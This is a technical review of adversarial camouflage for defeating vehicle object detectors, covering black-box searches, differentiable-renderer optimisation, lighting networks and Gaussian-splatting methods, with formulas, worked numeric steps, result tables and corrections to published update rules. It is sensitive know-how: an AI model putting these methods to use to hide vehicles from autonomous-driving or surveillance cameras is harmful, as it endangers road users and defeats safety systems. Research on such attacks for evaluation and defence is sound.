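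The targets were YOLOv3 and Mask R-CNN, a detector that also outlines each object. In one published picture, a detector has labelled the patterned car a cake. *CAMOU* reports that the pattern also worked in other environments and on other vehicles and detectors, but the 2019 review says it transferred between detectors "to a certain extent".

*CCA*, which shares two authors with *CAMOU*, argues that training the clone and the pattern alternately can leave both stuck at a poor solution, because each depends on the other. It also argues that the clone cannot represent the simulator's randomness, which can give the same pattern different scores in what should be the same view.

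*CCA* therefore drops the clone and uses an evolution strategy. The program makes $\lambda$ random variants $\zeta_k$ of the current pattern $c$, renders and scores them all, and moves the pattern towards the variants that scored low. Apart from one further weighting factor, the estimated gradient is

$$g = \frac{1}{\lambda\sigma^2}\sum_{k=1}^{\lambda}\beta_k\,(\zeta_k - c)$$

where $\sigma$ is the size of the random changes and $\beta_k$ is the number of standard deviations by which a variant's score lies above the average. The program then subtracts a small multiple of $g$ from the pattern. The error in the estimate shrinks with the square root of the number of variants, so halving it takes four times as many renders.

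The effect on the unpainted cars around the painted one was tiny. At places not used in the search, YOLOv3 drew correct boxes around these cars in 63.2% of images when the middle car had an ordinary colour, 61.8% when it had random camouflage and 60.5% when it had the learned pattern. The learned pattern's advantage over random camouflage was about five images in 360. But hiding an unpainted neighbour is much harder than hiding the painted car, so these results are not evidence that the evolution strategy is a worse search method than the clone.

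### Enlarging and repeating a small pattern

Wu, Ning and colleagues (2020), in *Physical Adversarial Attack on Vehicle Detector in the Carla Simulator*, moved the work to CARLA and used neither the detector's weights nor a differentiable renderer. Their attack has two parts. The first, enlarge-and-repeat, enlarges each cell of a small grid of colours into a bigger square and repeats the result over the whole body, giving the car a mosaic look. The search only has to choose the colours in the small grid, however large the finished texture is.

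The second part is a discrete search, here a genetic algorithm, which compares complete candidate patterns and needs no gradient. The program renders and scores a population of patterns, keeps the better ones, and mixes and randomly alters them to make the next generation. Scoring 50 patterns from 200 views each over 100 generations would take a million renders.

*CAMOU* tested its repeated square at several resolutions and, as *TACO* reports, found that a finer pattern does not necessarily fool the detector more often. Its best result came at 16 by 16 squares, and *CCA* adopted the same size. *DTA* also used this size when it rebuilt *CAMOU* in CARLA, and it changed two of Wu and colleagues' settings so that their method would also produce a 16-by-16 pattern.

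*CAMOU*'s finding has two possible explanations. Fine detail may be useless to the attacker because a camera blurs it at a distance. Or it may be useful but too hard to find with these methods. Going from 16 to 64 squares on a side increases the numbers that define a pattern from 768 to 12,288, and a clone trained on a limited set of patterns is unlikely to learn what each number does. The result fits both explanations, so it is weak evidence that coarse patterns are best in general.

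### Arranging stickers

*Universal Multi-view Black-box Attack against Object Detectors via Layout Optimization* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reduces the number of choices further by taking a pool of 30 ready-made pictures and searching for good places to stick them. It uses at most 15 stickers, each with two coordinates, a size and a picture, so the search has no more than 60 values to set. Four of the researchers also worked on FCA, the full-surface pattern from 2021.

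The program represents each sticker as a circle on the car's texture map because overlap between circles is easy to check. Two circles don't overlap if the distance between their centres is at least the sum of their radii. The program also rejects any circle whose centre is on a part of the map that can't be seen from outside, such as the cabin. It then fits a picture into each circle, renders the car from 176 directions, and counts the views in which the detector still recognises the car. If the count is no higher than the lowest so far, the layout becomes the new best. Each attempt starts from a new random layout, and the search ends when the count reaches zero or after 10,000 attempts.

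An optional step tries the pictures in the pool at each position and keeps the one that helps most. It lowered detection by about another 10 points on average. With 15 stickers and 30 pictures, it adds up to 450 textures to test per layout, which takes about 79,000 renders if the program checks each texture from every direction.

The best results came from a pool of adversarial patches that earlier researchers had made for other detectors, so some of this version's strength comes from gradient attacks. It lowered the share of correct detections by an average of 74 percentage points across four detectors. The detectors still found the car in 30% to 47% of views from three of the eight directions, but in under 20% from the other five.

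Wang, Yao and colleagues ran the search in Open3D, a simple renderer. They then moved the finished textures to Unreal Engine, filmed the car from a camera circling it, and tested 300 frames. The average drop shrank from 74 points to 31. Plain coloured circles kept far more of their effect than stickers showing animals. The drop caused by the circles went from about 41 points to 27, while the drop caused by the animal stickers went from about 47 to 11. The camera path changed along with the renderer, so the renderer may not explain the whole loss.

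The same test included the two older patterns. The figures are the percentage of frames in which each detector correctly found the vehicle at a confidence threshold of 0.5. The researchers call this measure P@0.5, but *CCA* uses that name for a different measure based on box overlap.

| Texture in Unreal Engine | YOLOv5x | Faster R-CNN | Mask R-CNN | RetinaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original paint | 76 | 97 | 100 | 87 |
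| *CAMOU* | 25 | 84 | 81 | 64 |
| Enlarge-and-repeat | 19 | 86 | 77 | 71 |
| Plain circles | 29 | 76 | 84 | 63 |
| Patch stickers | 35 | 74 | 81 | 48 |

All four patterns severely degraded YOLOv5x's performance but had much less effect on Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN. Testing only YOLOv5x would have made any of them look like a strong attack. The comparison also lacks a control with a random texture or randomly placed stickers.

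### What trial and error gains and costs

These methods need only the detector's output, so they work on a model whose weights are secret. They also work with any simulator, however realistic, and can directly optimise what the attacker cares about, such as the number of views in which the car goes undetected. The noRecognition project's patterns come from reinforcement learning, another form of trial and error. But the attacker has to run a very large number of images through the detector. A layout search that runs to its limit takes 1.76 million renders, even without the optional step. That is feasible with a copy of the detector on the attacker's own computer, but hardly feasible with the sealed camera system in someone else's car.

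The other drawback is that the patterns are coarse, and the evidence on how much this matters is mixed. In the Unreal test, CAC, a full-surface pattern computed with gradients, lowered detection by 59 points on average, nearly twice as much as the best sticker layout. FCA, which also used gradients, lowered it by only 22 points, less than the plain circles did. CAC used information about the detectors under attack, so its lead partly reflects that access.

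None of these studies tested its pattern on a physical object. The 2019 review notes that the *CAMOU* researchers never printed theirs, Wu and colleagues worked entirely in CARLA, and Wang, Yao and colleagues treat the Unreal test "as the physical adversarial attack". Their results can't show whether the colours survive printing, or whether a pattern works because of some peculiarity of the renderer. YOLOv5x also missed vehicles in their original paint in almost a quarter of the Unreal frames, whereas the detector in the 2019 Volvo and Volkswagen test found the plain cars in every photograph. The detectors and scenes differ, but a car that is already hard to detect in simulation may be easier to hide there than on a road.

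## Computing a pattern through a differentiable renderer

A search without gradients gets only one number from each rendered image, the detector's score. A differentiable renderer draws the car with arithmetic that a program can also trace backwards, so each image shows which way to change every point of paint that the renderer sampled. Wang and colleagues computed FCA, their full-surface pattern, from 12,500 simulator images used five times each, for a total of 62,500 renders, compared with up to 1.76 million for the sticker-layout search.

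### The loop

The game engine still supplies the street. The attacker collects images of the car from CARLA or a similar simulator and records the camera's position for each one. A program then repeats five steps:

1. Render the car alone, with the current texture, in the same pose as in the simulator's image.
2. Paste the rendered car over the simulator's car, using a mask that marks the car's pixels.
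3. Run the detector on the combined picture.
4. Compute the loss, a single number that falls as the detector does worse.
5. Carry the gradient of the loss back through the detector and the renderer to the texture, and adjust the texture slightly.

The combined picture in step 2 is

$$I_{adv} = m \odot R(M, x, \theta_c) + (1 - m) \odot I$$

$I$ is the simulator's image and $R$ is the renderer, which takes the car's 3D shape $M$, the texture $x$ and the camera position $\theta_c$. The mask $m$ is 1 on the car's pixels and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The older DAS method added the rendered car's pixel values to those of the original car. Wang and colleagues found that this made it hard for the optimisation to converge, so they replaced the original car's pixels with the rendered ones. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Wang and colleagues,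 2026) uses the same formula.

An ordinary renderer breaks the chain of gradients because it assigns each pixel entirely to one triangle of the car's surface. Liu and colleagues report that this causes trouble at outlines, at points where one part hides another, and at seams in the texture. Their renderer makes these transitions gradual, so that a pixel near an edge takes a little colour from both sides. It also blends neighbouring texture points when it looks up a colour. The problem is milder for paint than for shape, since changing a colour doesn't move any edges.

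A typical loss has a detection term and a smoothness term. The version in *Toward Robust and Accurate Adversarial Camouflage Generation against Vehicle Detectors* is

$$L = -\log\big(1 - \max_i h_i\big) + \frac{\beta}{N}\sum_{j,k}\Big[(x_{j,k}-x_{j+1,k})^2 + (x_{j,k}-x_{j,k+1})^2\Big]$$

$$h_i = \mathrm{IoU}(B_i, B_{gt})\; p_i\; o_i$$

For the detector's $i$-th box $B_i$, $p_i$ is the probability of "car" and $o_i$ is the score for containing any object. $\mathrm{IoU}(B_i, B_{gt})$ is the box's overlap with the true box $B_{gt}$, so boxes elsewhere contribute nothing. The maximum selects the strongest remaining box on the car. In the smoothness term, $x_{j,k}$ is the colour at row $j$ and column $k$ of the texture map, $N$ is the map's number of points, and $\beta$ sets the term's weight. This term penalises differences between neighbouring points, which discourages detail too fine to print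 or photograph.

### One step with numbers

Suppose the texture has only two neighbouring points, with shades $x_1 = 0.50$ and $x_2 = 0.60$ on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The picture has three pixels. Pixel A shows the first point, dimmed to 80% by the light. Pixel B shows the average of both points, also dimmed to 80%. Pixel C shows the road.

The best box on the car has a score of $h = 0.80$. Tracing the detector backwards shows that $h$ changes by 0.08, −0.02 and 0.05 per unit of brightness in pixels A, B and C. The slope of $-\log(1-h)$ at this score is $1/(1-0.80) = 5$, so the loss changes by 0.40, −0.10 and 0.25. The mask is 0 on the road, which removes pixel C, because the attacker can't paint the road. The renderer then passes the rest to the texture:

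$$\frac{\partial L_{det}}{\partial x_1} = 0.40 \times 0.8 + (-0.10) \times 0.4 = 0.28$$

$$\frac{\partial L_{det}}{\partial x_2} = (-0.10) \times 0.4 = -0.04$$

With $\beta/N = 0.1$, the smoothness term is $0.1\,(x_1 - x_2)^2$, which adds −0.02 to the first point's gradient and +0.02 to the second's. The totals are 0.26 and −0.02. With a step size of 0.1, the program subtracts a tenth of each total from that point's value, giving $x_1 = 0.474$ and $x_2 = 0.602$. The first point gets darker and the second slightly lighter, and the score falls from 0.8000 to about 0.7985. A real program corrects many thousands of points at once in this way, averaging over a batch of views, and repeats.

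### What the FCA loss attacks

FCA did better than DAS because of both its loss and its full coverage. Wang and colleagues use three separate loss terms to attack a box's overlap with the car, its object score and its "car" probability. They tested the terms alone and together, and counted how often the detector missed or mislabelled a car it had previously found.

With the overlap term alone, the pattern succeeded 91% of the time against YOLOv5 but only 56% against Faster R-CNN. All three terms together gave 89% against YOLOv5 and 74% against Faster R-CNN. An attacker who tested only on YOLOv5 would have chosen the overlap term alone and got a pattern that transferred badly. Adding the smoothness term lowered the success rate by one or two percentage points on each detector.

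The training and test pictures came from the same CARLA collection, originally made for DAS. To test FCA across distances and angles, Wang and colleagues also showed the detector the rendered car on a plain background. FCA succeeded in 69% to 100% of cases, depending on the view. This test used the same renderer that had produced the pattern, so the results are weak evidence of how the pattern would perform under other lighting.

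### Shadows and light

FCA's renderer lights the car with its own light source, regardless of the lighting in the background, so a car lit for daytime can be pasted into a night scene. The renderer also can't draw a transparent windscreen or the shadow of a nearby building. The attacker therefore computes colours using images that a real camera would not produce.

*DTA* trains a neural network to reproduce the game engine's effects. The training images show a virtual Toyota Camry in CARLA at 75 places, from eight directions, in 50 plain colours for each view. Only the colour changes within each set of 50, so the network can learn how the lighting affects any colour. Given a picture of the car, the network produces four maps of light and shade and combines them with a new texture by adding, subtracting and multiplying, all of which have gradients.

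*DTA* also gives an unusually clean comparison of gradients with the older search methods, because the rebuilt versions of *CAMOU* and enlarge-and-repeat used the same 16-by-16 repeated pattern. The figures are AP50 in CARLA towns not used for training.

| Texture | EfficientDet-D0 | YOLOv4 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal paint | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Random | 0.62 | 0.89 |
| *CAMOU* | 0.53 | 0.81 |
| Enlarge-and-repeat | 0.46 | 0.77 |
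| *DTA* | 0.34 | 0.76 |

Using gradients clearly helped against EfficientDet-D0 but barely helped against YOLOv4, where the genetic search came within 0.01 of DTA. On EfficientDet-D0, the random pattern alone had more than half of DTA's effect. DTA also did better than the older patterns on three other detectors and a different car, an Audi TT. It lowered AP50 to between 0.18 and 0.56, compared with 0.52 to 0.74 for the random pattern.

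DTA's weakness is that it lays the repeated square over the car with a flat projection, which puts colours in the wrong place on curved panels. To make the pattern tolerate these errors, DTA shifts, scales and rotates it at random during the optimisation. ACTIVE, from the same group, uses a projection closer to the game engine's.

*RAUCA* (Zhou, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) renders the car in two steps. First, the mesh renderer that FCA used puts each colour in its correct place on the body. A network like DTA's then takes the simulator's picture of a white car and produces two maps, one to multiply the rendered car by and one to add to it. The network therefore only has to learn the effects of light. In distant views the car fills few pixels, so errors on it would barely count in training. Zhou and colleagues corrected for this by weighting each picture by the image's area divided by the car's.

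They also varied the weather. Their 40,960 training pictures combine four heights of the sun with four densities of fog. Computing the pattern four ways shows how the weather and the lighting network interact. The figures are AP50 for YOLOv3, the detector under attack:

| Training pictures | Mesh renderer alone | With lighting network |
|---|---|---|
| One weather | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| 16 weathers | 0.64 | 0.30 |

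Varied weather helped only in combination with the lighting network. Without the network, the light on the car stayed the same under all 16 skies, and the pattern was no better than random paint, which scored 0.62 in the same study. The choice of loss mattered much less. When Zhou and colleagues replaced their loss with FCA's and changed nothing else, AP50 rose only from 0.30 to 0.33.

### Getting the gradient to the printed map

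FCA and the first version of RAUCA both used the gradient to optimise the small block of colours that the renderer stores for each triangle of the car's body, rather than the texture map itself. To make a printable map, they then had to stretch and reshape these blocks, which changed the optimised colours.

*Toward Robust and Accurate Adversarial Camouflage Generation against Vehicle Detectors*, the successor to *RAUCA*, carries the gradient through to the map itself. Adding the missing backward step alone still left large areas of the finished map as noise. The renderer filled each block by looking up a few places on the map, and the many points between those places never received a gradient, so they kept their random starting colours. The researchers reversed the procedure so that the program goes through the map point by point and shares each point's colour among the nearest entries in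 the block, which leaves no point out.

This repair had a small effect. Averaged over six detectors, AP50 was 0.201 with the mesh renderer alone, 0.091 with the lighting network added, and 0.082 when the gradient also reached the map. The repair may matter more in practice, because the attacker can now directly constrain the map that will be printed. One such constraint, smoothness, made this attack stronger. AP50 rose to 0.160 without it, whereas removing the smoothness term from FCA had slightly strengthened that attack. Smoothness may have helped here by spreading corrections to neighbouring points that few views reached, though the researchers didn't test this.

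The training pictures mattered more. With otherwise identical settings, AP50 fell from 0.233 after training in one weather to 0.17 with the first RAUCA's set of 16 weathers and 0.082 with a new set. The new set also has 16 weathers, but like the test pictures, it uses random camera positions and gives the car the dull surface of a sticker instead of car paint. Some of the gain therefore comes from training on pictures that resemble the test. This makes sense if the real wrap is a dull sticker, but less so if it is glossy film.

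The dull surface may also explain why the mesh renderer alone did much better here than in the first study, scoring 0.078 against YOLOv3 compared with 0.64 before. A surface that reflects little of its surroundings leaves less for the lighting network to correct. Other settings also changed between the two studies, so this is only a likely reason.

Each new vehicle needs a newly trained lighting network. The successor cut the time for one pass through the training pictures from 120 minutes to 9. Starting from a network already trained on several shapes reduced the passes needed for an Audi A2 from 26 to 5. The resulting pattern lowered that car's AP50 from 0.70 to 0.11.

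### A truck in a newer engine

*TACO* moved the method to Unreal Engine 5 and targeted YOLOv8, a more recent detector than the YOLOv3 that FCA and RAUCA attacked. The vehicle is an M923 military truck, and the pattern covers only the parts that an army would normally paint, not the wheels, bumper or exhaust. To show the network how light falls on the truck, the researchers give it a picture of the same truck in plain grey and a map of each pixel's distance from the camera. *TACO* presents the grey truck as an advance on RAUCA, which it describes as getting lighting information from the background. RAUCA in fact used a cut-out picture of a white car, so the two approaches are similar.

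*TACO* has a stricter goal than RAUCA. RAUCA's loss lowers only the "car" score, so a car that the detector labels as a boat counts as a success. *TACO* lowers the scores of all 80 classes in every box that lies mostly on the truck, so that the detector gives the truck no label.

AP50 for YOLOv8 fell from 0.73 with plain paint to 0.01 with the adversarial pattern. Random noice left it at 0.67, and ordinary military camouflage raised it to 0.81, so very little of the drop comes from simply having a pattern. AP50 fell less on detectors that the attack had not used: from 0.84 to 0.32 for Faster R-CNN, from 0.64 to 0.26 for DETR and from 0.64 to 0.24 for FCOS. The drop for FCOS overstates the attack's success, because FCOS still found the truck in 55% of the pictures, down from 75%. The pattern also made YOLOv8 report nonexistent objects beside the truck.

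The near-zero result for YOLOv8 (0.01) may also measure only how well the pattern fits the pictures it was computed from. The researchers set aside 17 positions in the virtual scene (17,000 pictures) for training and eight (8,000 pictures) for testing, but they write that they optimised the texture on "the 8000 unseen samples", which may be the test pictures. The rendering network had in any case seen all 25 positions, because the researchers divided its training data by texture rather than by position.

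Anyone reimplementing *TACO* should also check the formula that keeps colours between 0 and 1. The usual method is to clip them after each step, but *TACO* limits the gradient $g$ beforehand, to the range from $-x$ to $1-x$, where $x$ is the current colour value. Those limits suit a step that adds the gradient, but the program subtracts it, so a black point could go below zero. The limits should be $x-1$ and $x$.

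### Distant cameras and conflicting views

At twice the distance, a car covers a quarter as many pixels, so far fewer points on its texture receive a gradient, and the rest don't change. Optimizing a texture over such views therefore adjusts some points often and others hardly at all. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* fixes this by copying gradients between points. After each backward pass, a point without a gradient takes the gradient of the nearest point that has one, provided that point is within a set radius. If the radius is too large, points receive gradients from unrelated parts of the car.

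The other repair in the same study deals with views that disagree. A brighter door may hide the car from the left but expose it from the front, and averaging the two gradients can leave almost nothing. The program sorts the views by loss, with the hardest first, and removes from each gradient the part that lies along the earlier ones:

$$g_i^{\perp} = g_i - \sum_{j<i} \frac{g_i \cdot g_j^{\perp}}{\lVert g_j^{\perp} \rVert^2}\; g_j^{\perp}$$

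Here $g_i$ is the gradient from the $i$-th view, $g_i^{\perp}$ is the part of that gradient that remains, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. The texture update is the average of the $g_i^{\perp}$.

In an invented example with two texture points, the harder view has the gradient $(1, 0)$ and the easier one $(-0.8, 0.6)$. Their plain average is $(0.1, 0.3)$, and a small descent step using it lowers the loss in both views by 0.10 times the step size. With the repair, the easier view's gradient becomes $(0, 0.6)$ and the average becomes $(0.5, 0.3)$. The loss now falls by 0.50 times the step size in the harder view but rises by 0.22 times the step size in the easier one. The method therefore settles the conflict in favour of the view where the attack is doing worst, rather than removing the conflict as the researchers suggest. If the other view then becomes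 the harder one, the next step favours it instead.

Both repairs strengthened the attack in simulation. AP50 for YOLOv3 was 0.118 without them, 0.035 with copying alone, 0.086 with sorting alone and 0.022 with both. For Faster R-CNN, which the attack had not used, AP50 fell from 0.410 to 0.146. Copying accounted for most of the drop on both detectors and made each step 18% slower.

The height of the camera changed the results a great deal. The figures below are AP50 for YOLOv3, averaged around the car.

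| Camera angle above level | Normal paint | FCA | RAUCA | Gradient calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| 10° | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 30° | 0.96 | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| 60° | 0.45 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Average of eight angles | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.02 |

A dashboard camera sees the car ahead from almost level, with the bare tyres in full view. Every pattern worked least well at this angle, and FCA had almost no effect. A camera five metres above the road looks down at about 27 degrees at a spot on the road 10 metres away, and the patterns worked much better at such angles. The average over eight angles doesn't show how well a pattern works against either camera, and it includes steep views in which YOLOv3 often missed even the unpainted car.

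The gains in "attack success rate" reported in the study's summary, 13.46% across distances and 11.03% across angles, are percentage-point differences in AP50 between the new pattern and RAUCA. The comparison across angles appears to come from only one distance and one kind of light, 10 metres at sunset, because the same averages reappear under those headings in the other tests. The gap was wider at noon, when AP50 was 0.30 for RAUCA and 0.05 for the new pattern.

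Gradients from different detectors can conflict, just as gradients from different views can. Liu and colleagues attack several detectors at once and realign the gradients that oppose each other. They report that the conflicts become severe because a car's texture has far fewer adjustable points than a whole image.

### Testing in the simulator that supplied the training pictures

*DTA* and both versions of RAUCA tested their patterns at new places in CARLA, and the RAUCA tests also included new weather. The engine, its way of computing light and usually the car model stayed the same, so a pattern that exploits a peculiarity in CARLA's shading can keep its full effect in the test. A lighting network increases this dependence on CARLA, because it is trained on images from the same engine that later produces the test images.

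The two RAUCA studies give a rough idea of how much the results change when only the simulated test changes. Both tested published patterns on the same six detectors, in weather that RAUCA's training did not include. The figures are AP50 averaged over the detectors.

| Texture | First study | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| Normal paint | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| Random | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| FCA | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| ACTIVE | 0.52 | 0.23 |
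| First RAUCA | 0.40 | 0.17 |

The ranking is the same in both columns, but the first RAUCA's AP50 fell by more than half. The successor used the sticker surface, random camera positions and steeper views. These changes lowered AP50 by 0.10 for the normal car, 0.23 for the first RAUCA and 0.29 for ACTIVE. Readers can therefore compare patterns within a column, but not figures from different studies.

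*ALLUDE* tests patterns outside the setting that produced them. It moves CARLA's cars and streets to Unreal Engine 5.7 and draws the textures inside the engine, because pasting a pattern onto finished frames can misplace it by a few pixels and make an attack look stronger than it is. In this setting, RAUCA and the other patterns weakened once the camera moved. The light and materials still come from a game engine, whereas *R-PGA* computes patterns in scenes rebuilt from photographs.

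## Replacing the game engine with reconstructed scenes and physical light

*R-PGA*, published in March 2026, gives three reasons why earlier camouflage weakens outside the simulator. First, virtual scenes differ from real ones. Second, the renderers simplify light or leave it out, and they ignore the material of the paint. Third, a search that optimises average performance across views accepts patterns that fail badly in a few of them. Newer methods usually change both the images and the search, so it takes some work to find out which change made the patterns stronger.

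Attacks that use an ordinary renderer also have a practical drawback, because they need a 3D model of the exact car, which someone has to build. *3D Gaussian Splatting Driven Multi-View Robust Physical Adversarial Camouflage Generation* (Lou, Jia and colleagues, 2025) starts from photographs instead. Its method, PGA, was the first physical attack built on Gaussian splatting, and R-PGA is its successor. According to the paper's supplement, PGA needs 200 to 300 pictures of the car, which an attacker can take from a video.

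### A scene made of blobs

Gaussian splatting, which *3D Gaussian Splatting for Real-Time Radiance Field Rendering* (2023) introduced, rebuilds a scene from photographs as a large number of small, soft, coloured blobs. One program works out where the camera stood for each photograph and produces a sparse cloud of points as a by-product. The blobs start at those points. A second program then adjusts their positions, shapes, opacities and colours until the rendered scene matches the photographs. Each blob has the form

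$$g(x) = \exp\!\Big(-\tfrac{1}{2}(x-\mu)^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)\Big)$$

where $x$ is a point in space, $\mu$ is the blob's centre, and $\Sigma$ is a 3-by-3 matrix that sets its size, stretch and orientation. The value is 1 at the centre and fades towards 0.

To draw a picture, the renderer flattens every blob onto the image and sorts the blobs from front to back. The colour of a pixel is

$$C = \sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i\,\alpha_i \prod_{j=1}^{i-1}(1-\alpha_j)$$

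Here $c_i$ is the colour of the $i$-th blob. *Fourier Splatting* (2026) defines $\alpha_i$ as the blob's opacity multiplied by the value of the flattened blob at that pixel. The product term in the formula is the share of light that gets past the blobs in front.

Suppose three blobs cover a pixel, with brightnesses of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4 and $\alpha$ values of 0.6, 0.5 and 1, from front to back. The first contributes 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. It lets 40% of the light through, so the second contributes 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.18 and the third 0.4 × 1 × 0.2 = 0.08. The pixel's brightness is 0.38. The blobs' weights in this sum, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, are also the gradients of the pixel's brightness with respect to each blob's brightness. If making the pixel brighter by one unit raises the detector's score by 0.10, the same change to the first blob raises it by 0.06. The attacker can therefore send the gradient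 from the detector back to the blobs without a mesh or a texture map, and turn the blobs into a printable surface afterwards.

### Colours that change with the camera angle

A glossy door looks different as the viewer walks past it. To reproduce this, ordinary Gaussian splatting makes each blob's colour depend on the viewing direction $d$:

$$c(d) = \sum_{l=0}^{L}\sum_{m=-l}^{l} k_{lm}\,Y_{lm}(d)$$

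The functions $Y_{lm}$ are spherical harmonics, a standard set of smooth patterns on a sphere, and the coefficients $k_{lm}$ set how much each one contributes to the blob's colour. *ComplicitSplat* (Hull, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical setting of $L = 2$, which gives nine coefficients each for red, green and blue, or 27 per blob. The first of each nine adds the same amount from every viewing direction, and the other eight make the colour vary with direction.

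This causes trouble when a program changes the coefficients to fool a detector. Suppose two cameras see the same spot on a door, one from ahead of the car and one from behind. A bright spot lowers the detector's confidence in the first view, and a dark spot lowers it in the second. The program can give the spot a brightness of 0.9 from ahead and 0.1 from behind, so the attack succeeds in both views. Printed film can have only one colour at that spot. The attacker could print the average, 0.5, but it might not work in either view.

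Hull and colleagues use this property deliberately. They take someone else's published scene file, edit some of its views with an image generator, and retrain the blobs so the edits appear only from chosen directions. One of their cars looks ordinary from the ground and like road surface from above. They target software that takes rendered scenes as input, and exclude printed objects from their claims. The attack shows how large the error could be if someone optimised all 27 coefficients and then tried to print the result.

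Lou and colleagues found two causes of the problem in their own attack and made a change for each. Some blobs lie inside the car body rather than on its surface, so a different set comes into view as the camera moves. Extra terms during reconstruction pull the blobs to the surface. The second change is to let the attack adjust only the direction-independent coefficients, three numbers per blob instead of 27. (Their published update rule adds the gradient of the detector's confidence, which would make the car easier to detect. Anyone reimplementing PGA should subtract it.)

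The other 24 coefficients keep the values that the program fitted to the photographs, including the highlights and shadows from the day the photos were taken. PGA can randomly brighten or darken a finished picture, but it can't change the direction of the sunlight. The program therefore computes a pattern for noon light if the video was shot at noon.

### Separating the paint from the light

R-PGA deals with this by splitting the colour in the photographs into surface colour and light. On a matt surface, brightness is roughly the product of the two, so a patch with a brightness of 0.4 could have a surface colour of 0.5 in light of 0.8, or 0.8 in light of 0.5. One photograph isn't enough to tell which, but many photographs from different angles narrow down the possibilities, because highlights move with the camera while the surface colour stays the same.

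The process starts with a segmentation program, SAM, which cuts the car out of every photograph. The splatting program then reconstructs only the car. In place of direction-dependent colours, each blob gets an albedo (its surface colour without any lighting), a roughness, a metallic value and a surface direction $n$. The light leaving a point $x$ towards the camera is

$$L_o(\omega_o, x) = \int_{\Omega} f_r(\omega_i, \omega_o, x)\,L_i(\omega_i, x)\,(\omega_i \cdot n)\,d\omega_i$$

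The integral adds up the light $L_i$ arriving from every direction $\omega_i$ above the surface. The factor $\omega_i \cdot n$ reduces the contribution of light that arrives at a slant. The function $f_r$ gives the share that the surface reflects in direction $\omega_o$, towards the camera, and depends on the albedo, roughness and metallic value. This method is called physically based rendering because it computes a picture from a model of how light and materials behave.

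Most of the light on the car comes from an environment map, a panoramic image that records the brightness in each direction. Replacing a noon map with a dusk map relights the car. The attack changes only the albedo, so a highlight can move as the camera moves while the pattern stays the same from every angle.

The researchers mark the area for the pattern by putting coloured stickers on the car before photographing it. A useful side effect is that the program should then recover the roughness of a sticker in that area rather than that of car paint. The earlier results for RAUCA's successor suggest that this difference matters.

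Splitting the whole street into materials and light failed because the outer parts of the scene appear in few photographs, and errors in their shape, material and lighting made each other worse. R-PGA therefore uses a separate image-translation model for the background. The model takes the original picture, the relit car and the new environment map, and produces an image of the same street in the new light. The program then pastes the car into that image and runs the detector on the result.

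The background model was trained on 21,600 pairs of CARLA images, covering 18 vehicles in five kinds of weather. The method therefore still relies on the game engine for how a street looks at dusk, even though it was designed to avoid the engine's crude scenes. The published compositing formula also takes the car's unpainted parts from the original photograph. If applied as written, it relights the pattern and the street but leaves the windows and wheels in their original lighting.

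### Optimising for the average or for the worst case

The third complaint was about the search. Suppose the program has to choose between two textures across four conditions. The figures are the detector's confidence scores for the car, so lower is better for the attacker.

| Condition | Texture A | Texture B |
|---|---|---|
| Front, noon | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Side, noon | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Rear, noon | 0.05 | 0.30 |
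| Front, dusk | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.325 |
| Worst | 0.85 | 0.40 |

Expectation over transformation selects A, which has the lower average. A worst-case search, which minimises the largest loss over all conditions, selects B. At a confidence threshold of 0.5, the detector detects the car in one condition with texture A and in none with B. At 0.25, the threshold in the Peugeot test, it detects the car in one condition with A and in all four with B. Worst-case optimisation helps the attacker only if it brings the detector's confidence in the hard conditions below the target's threshold, and doing so may make the attack fail in some easy ones.

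Finding the true worst condition at every step would take too many renders. R-PGA instead divides the possible distances, directions, camera heights and environment maps into bins and keeps a difficulty score $s_i$ for each. After testing a bin, the program updates its score with the new loss $\mathcal{L}_i$, and it picks the next bins at random with probability $P_i$:

$$s_i \leftarrow \tfrac{1}{2}s_i + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathcal{L}_i \qquad\qquad P_i = \frac{e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

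Every score starts at 10, which forces the program to try all the bins early on. A first loss of 0.5 lowers a bin's score to 5.25, and with $\tau = 1$ the program is then about 115 times less likely to pick that bin than an untried one. Later, the program picks the bins with high losses most often.

The researchers prove that, if the scores equal the current losses, this sampling amounts on average to gradient descent on

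$$J = \tau \log \sum_{i=1}^{q} e^{\mathcal{L}_i/\tau}$$

where $q$ is the number of bins. $J$ lies between the largest loss and the largest loss plus $\tau \log q$. (The real scores also contain older losses, so the match is approximate.) With a small $\tau$, $J$ follows the worst condition closely. With a large one, it behaves much like the average.

R-PGA sets $\tau$ to 1. For the two textures in the table, $J$ is then 1.704 for A and 1.712 for B, so the program would still choose A, as it would with an ordinary average. With $\tau = 0.1$, the values are 0.850 and 0.474, and it would choose B. The outcome also depends on the scale of the loss. R-PGA's published formula adds up the confidences in a batch of eight pictures, and if all eight share one condition, the program would choose B even at $\tau = 1$. If each score reflects a single picture, the method only gives the hard conditions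 more weight in the average. With texture A, it would sample the dusk view 43% of the time instead of 25%.

Hard conditions may persist. When the researchers mapped the results of three earlier attacks, detectors found the car from much the same angles each time, which they attribute to the car's shape and its unpainted parts. If detectors recognize the car by its wheels and windows in a particular view, extra training on that view may achieve little and take effort away from views where the pattern could work.

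PGA has its own worst-case step, which acts on the background. The program first adds slight noise to the background to help the detector find the car, then adjusts the pattern to hide the car again. The noise is limited to 0.001, which on the usual scale from 0 to 1 is about a quarter of the smallest brightness step in an ordinary image file. Limits from 0.0001 to 0.01 all left AP50 for Faster R-CNN between 0.025 and 0.044, so the attack hardly depends on the exact limit.

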